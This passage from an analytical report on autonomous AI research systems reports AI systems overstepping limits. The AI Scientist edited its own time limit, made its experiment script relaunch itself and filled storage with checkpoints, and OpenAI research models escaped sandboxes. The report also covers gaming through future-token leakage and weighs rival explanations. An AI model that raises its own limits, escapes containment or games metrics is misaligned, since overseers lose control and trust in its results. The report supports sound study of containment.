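Individual cases offer some support for the ranking. When researchers asked how a family of mobile DNA elements spreads among different species of bacteria, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched a finding their group had not yet published. One success can't show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is correct. In the leukaemia work, the ranking served only to make a shortlist. Oncologists received the 30 top-ranked drug candidates and used their own criteria to choose five for laboratory testing.

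### Cycles and a shared record

Kosmos works in cycles, without a tournament or marks out of ten. In each cycle it launches up to ten tasks in parallel, some to analyse the dataset and others to search the literature. Kosmos then adds summaries of the agents' results to its structured world model, a shared record it uses to plan the next cycle. An average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, far more than one agent could carry out before losing track of its earlier work. The shared record lets one agent's finding shape another agent's task without either reading the other's full history.

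A study of brain cooling shows how the cycles build on one another. Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos chemical measurements from the brains of three groups of mice. Researchers had activated neurons that lower body temperature in two of the groups, letting one group cool down and keeping the other warm. The third was a control group. Only the cooled mice had been protected against brain injury, and the objective was to find metabolic changes that might explain why.

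Kosmos checked the groups, rescaled the data and looked for the chemicals that differed most. The strongest differences were in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Their precursors had fallen and the finished nucleotides had risen, which suggested that the cells were recycling old material, a process called salvage. A literature agent found that cells use salvage to save energy when cold or short of oxygen. Kosmos then tested a rival explanation, that the cells were making nucleotides from scratch, and rejected it after finding no strong correlation between the nucleotides and the raw materials for making them.

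The conclusion about salvage matched an analysis that human researchers had done but not yet published. The rejection of the rival explanation was less secure because, as Mitchener and colleagues point out, the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment. A proper test would require measuring how fast the cells were making each chemical. Kosmos could not ask for another experiment, as a scientist could have, and had to answer from the data it had.

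A run ends when Kosmos assesses the objective as complete. Nothing outside the system confirms this assessment, and it's hard to see what could for a goal such as proposing universal principles of brain wiring. Kosmos then writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the code of an analysis.

In one case, the team ran Kosmos for 35 cycles on protein data from neurons affected by Alzheimer's disease and generated reports after cycles 8 and 35. They found the discoveries from cycle 8 more cohesive, so they wrote new titles and summaries from that report and then generated a final report using the evidence from all 35 cycles. People, rather than the stopping rule, decided which account the final report would give, and the more cohesive account isn't necessarily more accurate.

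Academic groups that worked with the team assessed results after 5, 10 and 20 cycles and generally thought the longer runs were worthwhile. They reported that the number of valuable findings grew roughly in proportion to the number of cycles, but their estimates of how long the same work would have taken a person only about doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20. All of these figures are estimates by collaborators, some of whom helped write the paper, but they are human judgements of scientific value, which neither the rising Elo curve nor the Automated Reviewer's scores can provide.

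### Searching harder against a model's judgement

Kosmos relies heavily on statistical significance, which indicates that chance alone would rarely produce a result at least as strong. Mitchener and colleagues report that it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and that it invents unusual measures that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret. A statistically significant result can be trivial, and a larger search produces more such results by chance. If a system tested 200 nonexistent effects at the usual 5 per cent threshold, without correcting for the number of tests, it would find about ten significant results. Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automated way to tell whether a claim is accurate, novel and scientifically significant, so experts have to sort through the reports.

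The same difficulty affects any search that keeps whatever a model scores highest. Suppose that a judge's score for each hypothesis is its true value plus an unrelated error, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of ten hypotheses would have a score of about 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1. The best-scoring of 1,000 would have a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. The larger search does find a better hypothesis, but half of the apparent improvement is error, and a system that has only the scores can't separate that error from the real improvement.

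Real judges can do worse than this because their errors aren't random. If a model gives higher ratings to confident and detailed proposals, an agent that rewrites proposals based on earlier wins can keep raising the score by adding confidence and detail without improving the science. Gottweis and colleagues note that Co-Scientist doesn't directly optimise for Elo. It does so indirectly, though, because the evolution agents work on the top-ranked hypotheses and the other agents receive feedback from the tournament. Ratings would be expected to rise, as they did across 203 goals, whether the hypotheses were becoming more valuable or only more persuasive to Gemini.

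Google's developers reply that ranking is a small part of what the system does. According to Google DeepMind, Co-Scientist uses most of its computation to verify hypotheses against literature and data. It can search the web and consult ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and UniProt, a database of proteins. Gottweis and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately. Giving the reflection agent search tools prevented hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible. A debate format improved the ranking and reduced positional bias, a model's tendency to favour one of two texts because of the order in which they appear.

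A literature search can show that a hypothesis contradicts existing knowledge or has already been published, but it can't confirm a claim that is really new. Co-Scientist also depends on open-access papers and has little access to negative results, so an idea that several laboratories have tried and dropped without publishing may look plausible and untested. Debate helps less with mistakes that the debaters share, and Co-Scientist's debaters and judge all run on Gemini.

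Feedback from experts is the strongest part of the reply because it comes from outside the model. But experts took part in all the laboratory validations, so good laboratory results reflect their choices as well as the tournament rankings. Gottweis and colleagues call for more objective measures than the current rankings.

### Redirecting a run

Kosmos, as published, doesn't let scientists intervene between cycles, so they learn that a run has gone in the wrong direction only from the finished reports. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such interventions. It cites earlier studies in which language models' ideas looked more novel as proposals but were less feasible, lost some of their novelty once carried out, and resembled one another when a model generated many. The system therefore leaves most of the execution to agents and lets a scientist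 choose the direction.

DiscoveryAgent divides a run into rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis. Within a round, a director agent sends queries one at a time to agents that write code or search for information. The director can end the round early if it has enough evidence. The system adds the findings to a written memory and then pauses. Another agent proposes hypotheses for the next round, each with a justification and a plan. The scientist can accept one, edit it, ask for others or write a new one, and can add general guidance, such as to avoid causal language. Before deciding, the scientist can question an audit agent that searches the complete record of the run. In autonomous mode, the system skips the pause and uses its own proposal. The run ends after a set number of rounds.

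Queen and colleagues compared the two modes on ProteinGym, a collection of experiments that measure how changing a protein's amino acids affects its function. The system built a program to predict these effects, and the team tested the program on measurements withheld from the agents. They scored its predictions for each of 217 experiments by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the variants matches the measured order exactly and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.551 for the steered run and 0.531 for the autonomous one. The steered predictor did better in 134 experiments, and its correlation was 0.038 higher on average across all 217. The two predictors ranked second and third among 113 methods.

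A machine learning researcher with experience of proteins guided the system towards a predictor that learns the effects of mutations directly from measured examples. In autonomous mode, the system instead combined the scores of existing models.

Queen and colleagues still do not attribute the whole advantage to steering, because the systems they compared also differed in their research budgets and in the models that did the work. The difference is statistically significant across proteins (p = 0.0006), but the comparison involves only one steered run and one autonomous run, so a second autonomous run or a different scientist might have changed the gap. An ordinary coding agent that kept working towards a fixed goal reached 0.530, almost the same as DiscoveryAgent in autonomous mode.

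ProteinGym also supplies a measured score, which an open objective lacks. Human judgement should matter more without one, and three longer studies suggest how. An astronomer who used DiscoveryAgent to estimate the distances of galaxies repeatedly had to decide whether to prioritise identifying nearby galaxies or estimating distances accurately, and also judged when to stop. An economist studying the cost of home insurance repeatedly had to steer the system away from causal claims that the data couldn't support. A computational biologist found that the system's first hypotheses often needed substantial editing before they addressed a biologically meaningful question, and that the system emphasised results that passed strict statistical filters, much as Kosmos does. Queen and colleagues report no autonomous run of these studies for comparison.

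In the biologist's study, the system proposed the central hypothesis itself, in the fifth round, after several earlier ideas had failed. It suggested that genes in immune cells that both respond to many other genes and influence many others are especially likely to be linked to disease. Queen and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a later analysis. They also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to generate 100 hypotheses after exploring the same data. Only one combined the two properties, and it used them to predict which gene in a stretch of DNA causes disease, an idea the DiscoveryAgent analyses didn't support. This compares many rounds of analysis with a single list, so it is better evidence for looking at results before choosing the next hypothesis than for having a person make the choice.

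## Limits on time, money, tools and subject matter

People who give an AI system a broad objective usually limit how long it may work, what it may spend, which tools it may use and which subjects it may study. The effect of a limit depends on who or what enforces it. A limit written in the instructions works only if the model follows it. The harness can stop a program or refuse a request, and the computing environment can make an action impossible, for example because the system lacks a password. A filter can reject an objective before any research begins, and a person can withhold approval.

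| System | What the limit covers | Limit | Where it is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, with templates | Experiments for each idea | 5 | Harness |
| | Repair attempts for each experiment | 4 | Harness |
| | Running time of an experiment | 7,200 seconds (2 hours) | Harness |
| The AI Scientist, template-free | Running time of each node in the search | 1 hour | Harness |
| Kosmos | Length of a run | Up to 12 hours, typically 20 cycles | The company's service |
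| | Price of a run | $200 at launch | The company's service |
| Fujimura's agents | Time to a first draft | 12 hours, not counting stops at usage limits | Instructions |
| | Time to respond to the review | 2 hours | Instructions |
| | Storage | 10 GiB (about 10.7 gigabytes) | Instructions |
| | Experiments | Two at a time, up to 30 minutes each | Instructions |
| | Spending on the critic, a second model that comments on candidate questions | $20 | Stated budget |

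### Limits that exist only as instructions

Fujimura's instructions also forbade the agents to read files from earlier runs. A separate configuration hid Fujimura's own notes and earlier conversations from the agents, but no access control would have stopped them from opening the earlier runs' files.

The agents listed the same satellite dataset in all five runs, and the last two studies used the same inventory of American wetlands. Fujimura attributes this convergence partly to the procedure and partly to the model, and writes that no run could see another. But the later runs could have looked at the earlier ones, because only an instruction told them not to. An enforced limit would have ruled out copying. Fujimura reports no breach of the instruction, and the pilot run arrived at the same satellite dataset with no earlier runs in its workspace, so copying isn't needed to explain the overlap.

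The agents also had partial control over the 12-hour deadline. Stops at usage limits did not count towards the 12 hours, so an agent had to set a later deadline after each one. In three runs, after the software automatically shortened the agent's conversation to save space, the agent mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds. One agent noticed the mistake and withdrew the extension. The error made no practical difference, since Fujimura's separate records show that every draft was finished at least 17 minutes early. But it shows that a time limit can shift without any attempt to evade it if the system is the only one keeping time.

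The agents spent far less than the $20 budget. Each consulted the critic once, at a cost of about $2, so these runs can't show what an agent would do when its budget is nearly spent.

Written rules can cover things that software has trouble checking. A harness can track time and spending, but it can't easily check whether a study treats personal data properly. Fujimura's instructions included rules on privacy and data about people.

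### Timeouts, repairs and the price of a run

The template version of The AI Scientist has firmer limits. If an experiment crashes, the harness records the error and sends it, with the failing code, to Aider, a coding assistant. Aider writes a correction and the harness runs the experiment again, with up to four repairs allowed. Yamada and colleagues set the two-hour timeout for each experiment. If every repaired version also got the full two hours, five experiments could take 50 hours. A real run would normally be much shorter, because code that crashes tends to do so early.

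The template-free version allows each node one hour, but it runs several nodes at once, and its later stages continue until the computing budget runs out. The time limit on a single experiment is therefore a poor guide to the total cost, though it does restrict what the system can discover. Neither version could detect an effect that appears only after a day of uninterrupted training.

A timeout stops a program but does not specify what the model should do next. The model might use less data, write faster code or drop the experiment, and each choice changes what the study can show. A model that can edit the code setting the limit can also change the limit, as The AI Scientist did in 2024.

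Kosmos's price restricts the scientist more than it restricts the software. In the launch announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) described the price of $200 a run as heavily discounted and offered academics some free use. They often run Kosmos several times on the same objective to see the different directions it might take. Five runs would have cost $1,000 at that price. They recommend saving Kosmos for valuable targets, as a laboratory would save a reagent kit.

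In Rodriques and Hinks's experience, the longer Kosmos works, the more likely it is to pursue spurious correlations or other unpromising leads. They suspect that the value of a run would start to fall beyond some length, but they don't say what length. Limiting runs to 20 cycles may therefore protect the quality of the results as well as the budget.

### Missing tools and a person's approval

A limit built into the computing environment doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Fujimura told the reviewer agent to rerun each study without calling other AI models through their programming interfaces, and enforced this by withholding the keys, or passwords, that such calls require. The research agent's subscription also limited it, since work stopped when the agent used up its allowance until more became available. The five runs needed 12 restarts for this reason, and one run spent 6.3 hours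 waiting.

Limits on access can also determine which questions a system studies. Fujimura's procedure told the agents to discard any question that depended on a technology they couldn't use. In one run, the second-highest-scoring candidate was whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped it because it could not get the trained model or its outputs. Another candidate failed because access to an archive of weather forecasts required approval. A human researcher might have asked the owners for access and waited for a reply.

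The template-free version of The AI Scientist has broader access to data. It can load datasets from Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and its prompt lists ten example datasets. For data that Hugging Face lacks, people must download the files and add directions for using them. Adding a dataset can widen the system's choice of subjects without changing its objective.

Sometimes the system has to stop and ask a person for permission. Fujimura was available to decide such requests, but the agents made none in the five runs. That made the runs more autonomous, but they provide no evidence about how an agent would respond to a refusal.

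Other approvals govern what people may do with the system's output. Before submitting papers written by The AI Scientist to the workshop, Yamada and colleagues obtained permission from the conference leadership, the workshop's organisers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia. They planned to withdraw the papers so as not to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on standards for such work. None of these limits applied to The AI Scientist while it was running.

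### Screening research goals and hypotheses

Limits on subject matter are harder to enforce by setting a number or withholding a password. Much research is dual-use, meaning people could use the same knowledge to help or harm. Co-Scientist includes safety among its default criteria, and Gottweis and colleagues describe several checks built around the system.

The software reviews each goal when a scientist enters it, and rejects any that seems potentially unsafe. It also reviews the hypotheses that the agents generate. If a hypothesis fails, it doesn't enter the tournament, the agents don't develop it further, and the scientist doesn't see it. The meta-review agent can also alert the scientist if the research is moving in an unsafe direction.

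Scientists will know something is wrong if their goal fails, but they may not realise that the software has removed a hypothesis. The system logs its activity and records the reasoning behind its safety reviews so that its decisions can be checked.

Gottweis and colleagues tested how Co-Scientist screens research goals. They used language models to write 1,200 goals on 40 topics, each designed to draw the system into unsafe work. Co-Scientist passed every check in what they call a preliminary analysis. The goals are sensitive, so the team has not published them but offers them on request.

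The significance of the filter's perfect score on 1,200 goals depends on how well those goals represent real misuse. If they were a random sample of the unsafe goals people would enter, the score would imply with 95 per cent confidence that the filter lets through fewer than about one in 400. But language models wrote them, so they were not a random sample, and a determined person might phrase a goal differently.

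The test also included only goals the system should reject, so a filter that rejected everything would have passed. Co-Scientist doesn't reject everything, since it worked on the 203 goals in the study of its ratings. But the test can't show how often the filter blocks legitimate work, such as research on a dangerous infection.

Google added further screening to Co-Scientist before the 2026 release. Google DeepMind reports in its announcement that independent evaluators examined how people might misuse the system in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The developers used the findings to build classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, for flagging unethical research goals and making the system less likely to show unsafe information. The announcement gives no figures for how well the classifiers work.

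Even an accurate filter on research goals can assess only the text it receives. Suppose a scientist asks what allows a virus to infect a particular kind of cell. This is an ordinary medical question, and most answers would be harmless or useful for treatment, but a later hypothesis might suggest a change that would make the virus more dangerous. The filter could classify the goal correctly and still miss this risk, because the hypothesis would not exist yet when the filter ran. When an objective leaves more freedom to the system, it is harder to predict from the wording where the research will lead.

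Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge the risk that safe goals can lead to unsafe hypotheses. Their main safeguard against it is the review of hypotheses, which the 1,200-goal test didn't measure. They argue that developers should test every component separately, including how the system handles intermediate hypotheses.

Reviewing a hypothesis for safety is also difficult. In the published design, the first review includes a preliminary safety assessment but doesn't use web search, so it could miss a danger that only a recent paper makes clear. The system is also meant to produce new ideas, and a new idea may carry a risk that nobody has described. Gottweis and colleagues want human experts involved because language models may not match expert judgement in specialised fields. A stricter filter would catch more of these cases, but it would also block more useful research on the same diseases.

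### How OpenAI contains its research models

Companies that train the underlying models have to limit agents before knowing how they will behave. OpenAI tightened its limits several times in 2026. In July, models it was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had removed the models' usual safety restrictions because it expected the sandbox to contain them.

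OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks.

In a second breach, on 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Training restarted on 1 October. In both cases, the company had relied on isolation rather than on the model following instructions, and the isolation failed. Enforced limits therefore need testing, even though they are usually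 stronger than written ones.

OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access, under the rules in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break this containment so that staff can find and fix weaknesses.

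After the July incident, OpenAI had tried a partial separation that kept some connections for measurement, logging and identity checks. Its testing agents then found weaknesses in almost all of these services, Business Standard reports. The company has since fixed the weaknesses and tightened the network, but the finding helps explain why it chose to remove live access altogether.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web material where models in training can still practise using a browser without contacting real sites. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluations. It plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't explained how good those safeguards must be.

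OpenAI can also stop jobs centrally through *Control Room*, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The software refuses the request if a person or monitoring program has ended the job, and it refuses all requests if Control Room stops working. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored authorisations, which help the system handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

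This design keeps the stopping mechanism out of the code for individual experiments. Researchers at OpenAI write that code in many ways and change it often, so the company considers it a poor place for a critical safeguard. The same reasoning applies to any AI scientist system that writes or edits its own experiments.

The 35 seconds begin only after a decision to stop. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a possible problem. If the alert concerned a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then had up to 30 minutes to show that it was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't, according to Help Net Security. Under those targets, an agent could continue for about an hour before the halt, although a monitoring program can now end a job directly. The halt can't undo what the agent has already done. Monitoring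 also added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

At OpenAI, people decide whether a research job may start and whether a model may leave the research stage. Every research job that runs a model as an agent needs an approved safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the risks are acceptable. The company also requires a safety review before staff can use a model for practical work, and another before its release. After the first review, staff can give the model access to the wider internet, company messages and code, as IT之家 reports, and the company relies more on monitoring and the model's safety training. A research assistant that searches the current literature, as Co-Scientist does, needs at least some of this wider access.

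## The runs in which The AI Scientist changed its own time limit

Sakana AI and its academic partners released The AI Scientist in August 2024. In a short passage on running code safely, Lu and colleagues (2024) report that when some experiments ran past their time limit, the system "attempted to edit the code to extend the time limit arbitrarily" instead of trying to make the experiments faster.

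The passage describes two other episodes. In one run, the system added a command to the experiment file that ran the file again. Each new copy could start another, and the number of running programs grew until a person stepped in. In another run, the system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network in training, after every update. People usually save checkpoints much less often because they take up storage. For example, 10,000 copies of 100 megabytes each would fill a terabyte. The system's checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte.

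Sakana AI called the time-limit and relaunch episodes "bloopers" in its announcement, *The AI Scientist*, and published screenshots of the edits. A reader later transcribed the model's notes from the screenshots. The model had written "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds", and then that it needed to modify experiment.py to "Increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle ...". Its reason for the relaunch was "This will ensure the next experiment is automatically started after the current one completes".

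Two years later, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) included the story among 26 anecdotes about AI systems that found unexpected solutions. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune worked on both this collection and The AI Scientist. The chapter on The AI Scientist quotes a new statement from the system's developers and reproduces the edits, with a caption explaining that the model raised the timeout from two hours to four.

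The three accounts agree on the outline but differ in some details that matter later:

| | Lu and colleagues | Sakana AI | Dharna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Attempts to extend it "in some cases" | One case | One case, from two hours to four |
| Relaunch | Programs multiplied until a person intervened | The script called itself endlessly | The script called itself endlessly and crashed |
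| Checkpoints | Nearly a terabyte | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Isolation | "Minimal direct sandboxing" | Sandboxing suggested as a remedy | A "controlled sandbox" |

### Three readings

The developers think the system tried to get around a constraint. Lu and colleagues call its edits to the time limit creative but warn that bypassing an experimenter's constraints has implications for AI safety. In the 2026 statement, the developers describe "sneaky ways to run code for longer" and to raise the chance of success.

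There is a good case for this reading. The model had information that its run had stopped after two hours, and it labelled the number a limit in its own notes. It could have trained the network for fewer steps or used less data. A new research assistant whose run had stopped after two hours would probably guess that this was the time allowed, even without a rule against changing it.

A program may fail to do what its developers wanted even when it breaks no rule. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that learned to control the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Nobody had thought to forbid this, because no engineer would have used the coils that way. The physicists asked the team not to do it again, and the team removed those coils from the program's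 control and retrained it. The AI Scientist's developers may likewise not have thought to forbid changing the time limit, and the change would still be a failure to do what they wanted.

In the post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, sums up the episodes as "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself. To write the science paper." Mowshowitz reads them as an early case of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as computing power, because these help with almost any goal.

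On this reading, the goal's harmlessness is part of the evidence, because nobody had asked the system to acquire anything, and writing a machine learning paper doesn't seem to call for extra copies of a program. Mowshowitz agrees that this was a harmless toy example and calls that the best kind, because people can see the pattern before a more capable system can do damage. The post quotes an argument attributed to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that agents under time pressure would learn to manage their memory, and from there learn about resources, power-seeking and eventually deception. But it also includes the more cautious remark that much depends on how well the system understood what it was trying to do.

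In a comment on the copy of the post on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI safety, nostalgebraist argued that the system had broken no rule. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the timeout was in the experiment file, which the system had been asked to edit, and the instructions didn't distinguish it from the rest of the file. To the commenter, the relaunch looked like a misunderstanding of a confusing prompt, and the checkpoints looked like waste. If that is right, the model made some poor edits to an experiment, and the developers described them as if the model had tampered with the program supervising it.

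### The file the model edited

The template version of The AI Scientist has two kinds of code that are easy to confuse. The experiment file, experiment.py, starts as part of the template and contains the training code and measurements that the model is supposed to change. The harness runs this file and, in the released version, stops it at the time limit. According to nostalgebraist, the released system can't modify the harness.

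The evidence strongly suggests that the model edited the experiment file rather than the harness. The model names that file in its note about the time limit, and Lu and colleagues also place the relaunch command there. nostalgebraist points out that the code in the screenshot of the timeout edit compares the current time with og_t0, a variable the released templates use to time the experiment. The released harness measures time differently.

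Sakana AI wrote that the system was "modifying and launching its own execution script". This is true in a narrow sense, because the harness executes the experiment file. Readers could easily take it to mean that the system had rewritten the program controlling it, but none of the accounts contains evidence of that.

It is less clear how a time limit got into the experiment file. None of the released templates has one there, though nostalgebraist suggests that an earlier version did. The model's notes listed adding "a mechanism to handle timeouts" as one option, so it may instead have written the check itself on an earlier attempt, in which case it was raising a limit that it had set.

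Whether the edit worked also depends on where the limit was enforced. If the only limit was in the experiment file, changing it to four hours would have given the experiment four hours. If the harness also enforced a two-hour limit from outside, as it does in the released version, it would still have stopped the experiment at two hours. Both 2024 accounts describe an attempt, and none of the three accounts reports a run continuing past two hours.

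### What the model had been told

The published prompt for running experiments doesn't mention a time limit. It contains an idea, a maximum number of runs, the baseline results, and instructions to plan the experiments and change the code. nostalgebraist looked through the released prompts and code comments and found no warning against changing the timeout, though an earlier, unpublished version could have contained one.

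The model received notice of the time limit when an experiment hit it. Lu and colleagues explain that the harness sent timeouts back to Aider for repair, as it did with crashes. The developers' procedure therefore presented a timeout as a fault that the model should correct by editing the code. Raising the limit was a bad correction but probably the easiest one, because it meant changing one number instead of redesigning the experiment.

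Another episode in the 2024 paper supports this explanation. The developers had forgotten to create a folder for the results in one of their templates. In every run that went on to produce a paper, the model fixed the error, and Lu and colleagues list this among the "unexpected positive results from the lack of guardrails". In both this case and that of the time limit, something stopped the experiment and the model edited the code to remove the obstacle. The developers welcomed the folder fix but objected to the change to the time limit. A person could tell the two obstacles apart by thinking about why each was there, but the published instructions contained nothing to help the model do so.

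The sentence in the prompt that matters for the relaunch says that after each change "we will run the command" that starts the experiment, and continues in capital letters, "YOUR PROPOSED CHANGE MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". The developers meant that the edited file had to work with their command. nostalgebraist thinks the model took this to mean that its change should run the command. This fits well with the model's stated reason, which was that the next experiment would start automatically.

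The prompt's phrase "we will run" implies that someone else will do it, so the mistake wasn't inevitable. A system trying to get more experiments could also have made this edit, because the harness allowed five for each idea and copies that the file started by itself may not have counted towards that limit. But confusion seems more likely, since an endless chain of copies is a poor way to get useful results, and here it ended when it crashed or a person stopped it.

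The checkpoints are the weakest evidence for Mowshowitz's reading. The developers recommended storage limits after the episode, but none of their accounts mentions a limit in place at the time, so the system doesn't appear to have evaded anything. The checkpoints also didn't give it any new ability. They might have had a scientific use, since one of the three templates dealt with how a network's behaviour changes during training, but the developers don't say which template the system was using. nostalgebraist thinks the system was obviously just wasting time and space.

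### Whether there was a sandbox

The accounts conflict most directly on whether the system was isolated. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had "minimal direct sandboxing in the code". They recommended running it in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer, and limiting its storage and internet access. nostalgebraist concluded that there was no sandbox. In 2026, however, Dharna and colleagues wrote that the system worked in "a controlled sandbox environment" and sometimes targeted the sandbox.

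Both of the developers' statements could be true if they ran the whole system on a separate machine but added little protection inside it. The 2024 description still deserves more weight because the developers wrote it closer to the events, it was unflattering to them, and it fits what happened. A sandbox with sensible limits on storage and on the number of running programs would have stopped the checkpoints well before they reached a terabyte, and the relaunches before anyone had to intervene. The system also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries (packages of ready-made code), which a stricter environment could have blocked.

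None of the three accounts shows the system escaping its sandbox, if there was one. The 2026 collection uses the heading *The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints*, but the edits it describes changed the experiment file and started more copies of it, without giving the system access to another computer or to data it wasn't supposed to be able to reach. By contrast, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did escape their sandbox.

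### The logs that would settle it

The developers probably had most of the evidence needed to resolve these questions, at least at the time. Lu and colleagues write that they stored copies of all files when the system executed them. For the timeout, the most useful records would be:

- the experiment file before and after each edit, which would show who put the limit there and whether a comment forbade changing it;
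- the harness code in use that day, which would show whether a second limit applied from outside;
- the full exchange between the harness and the model, including the exact message after the timeout;
- the start and stop times, which would show whether the edited experiment ran for more than two hours.

The same records for the relaunch would show whether the model discussed the limit on the number of runs. The accounts also leave out which language model made each edit, although the developers tested several, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

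The developers offer all the runs from the paper on the GitHub page for *The AI Scientist*, with about 50 ideas for each model on each template. But nostalgebraist couldn't match the screenshots to any of the released logs, and asked the developers for clarification. The 2026 account adds the developers' recollections and clearer captions, but no logs.

The public runs could still help show how often this happened. The developers write "occasionally" and "in some cases", and the system produced hundreds of papers. Nobody has reported how many experiments timed out, or how often the model responded by shortening the experiment. Extending the limit after three out of four timeouts would suggest a strong tendency, while doing so after three out of 300 would look more like an occasional bad repair. A count from the released logs would miss any earlier runs that the developers left out.

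An experiment could also distinguish between the readings without the original logs. Researchers could put a two-hour limit in the experiment file and run the system many times, clearly telling it in half of the runs not to change the limit. Nostalgebraist's explanation would gain a lot of support if the edits nearly disappeared in those runs, while the developers' concern would look much stronger if they continued. This should still be possible with the models from 2024 that had downloadable weights.

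The result might not carry over to more capable models, which may notice that they are being tested. Dharna and colleagues report that Claude 3 Opus, when asked a question whose answer was in one sentence hidden among unrelated documents, suspected that someone had inserted the sentence as a joke or a test. They warn that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use.

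On the present evidence, nostalgebraist is almost certainly right about the file and probably right about the relaunch. The developers are right that the model raised a limit when they wanted a shorter experiment, but the evidence doesn't support calling this "sneaky", which implies that the model understood the rules and tried to hide something. The model openly stated what it was going to do. Mowshowitz's reading could still be correct as a prediction about more capable systems, but three selected episodes, each with a simpler explanation, are weak evidence for it.

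### Does the motive matter?

Another commenter under the post compared the model to a junior engineer who makes a failing test pass by increasing its timeout. Such an engineer has usually misunderstood the test's purpose and isn't trying to deceive anyone. The commenter added that in some sense the reason doesn't matter, because a system that treats a human-made barrier as an obstacle has misbehaved whether or not it understood the barrier's purpose.

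This is right about containment. A spending limit has failed if the system can raise it, and the extra spending costs the same whether the system is confused or scheming. In both cases, the remedy is to enforce the limit somewhere the model can't edit. Sakana AI and Mowshowitz disagree about how worrying the episodes were, but both recommend sandboxing.

Extending the time limit can also make the scientific results misleading. If a new method trains for four hours and the baseline had only two, the new method may look better just because it had more time, whatever the motive for the extension. Lu and colleagues already list fair comparisons of running time among the system's difficulties.

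But the motive matters for predicting what later systems will do. If the model was confused, clearer instructions should help, and the problem should shrink as models get better at understanding what people want. If it was pursuing resources because they were useful, the problem could get worse, since a more capable system would find more ways to get them and might hide what it was doing. The developers raise this concern when they write that such attempts were easy to spot in 2024 and ask what "a more Machiavellian and devious agent" might try.

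The model's notes can't fully explain why it changed its time limit. They read like the notes of a program trying to fix an error, but Dharna and colleagues call it an open question whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable account of why it acted. Even complete logs of what the model did and wrote may not reveal why it broke a rule, though they would be enough to establish whether it did.

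## Shortcuts and false findings in pursuit of an objective

A system told to find something new and significant can report success without having found anything. It may have raised its score without addressing the research question (gaming), or done or described the work badly (incompetence). It may also have run so many tests that some came out positive by chance. The finished paper can look equally convincing in all these cases, so readers need evidence from outside the paper to tell them apart.

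### Predicting text the model can already see

The AI Scientist's clearest cases of gaming come from its language-modelling template, which trains a small network to predict the next token, or piece of text, in Shakespeare's plays and two other standard text collections. The 2024 paper, *The AI Scientist*, reports that a few of the system's ideas "effectively cheat by subtly leaking information from future tokens". The supplement to Yamada and colleagues' 2026 paper lists the same fault as a common failure of this template.

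The leak improves perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p at each of N positions, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all positions)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1.

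During training and testing, the computer processes a whole passage at once, so later tokens are already in memory. A mask normally stops the calculation at each position from using them. Suppose the system adds a component that averages features over the whole passage, perhaps to capture its style. The average used at position 50 then contains information about token 51, which the model has to predict. If this revealed one token in ten with certainty and changed nothing else, a perplexity of 10 would fall to 10^0.9, or about 7.9.

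The gain is worthless, because a model writing new text has no later tokens to look at. Testing on text kept out of training wouldn't expose the fault, since the leak is there too. The size of the gain is a better clue, because people have optimised this task so thoroughly that large improvements are hard to find. A sudden drop of a fifth should make a researcher suspicious.

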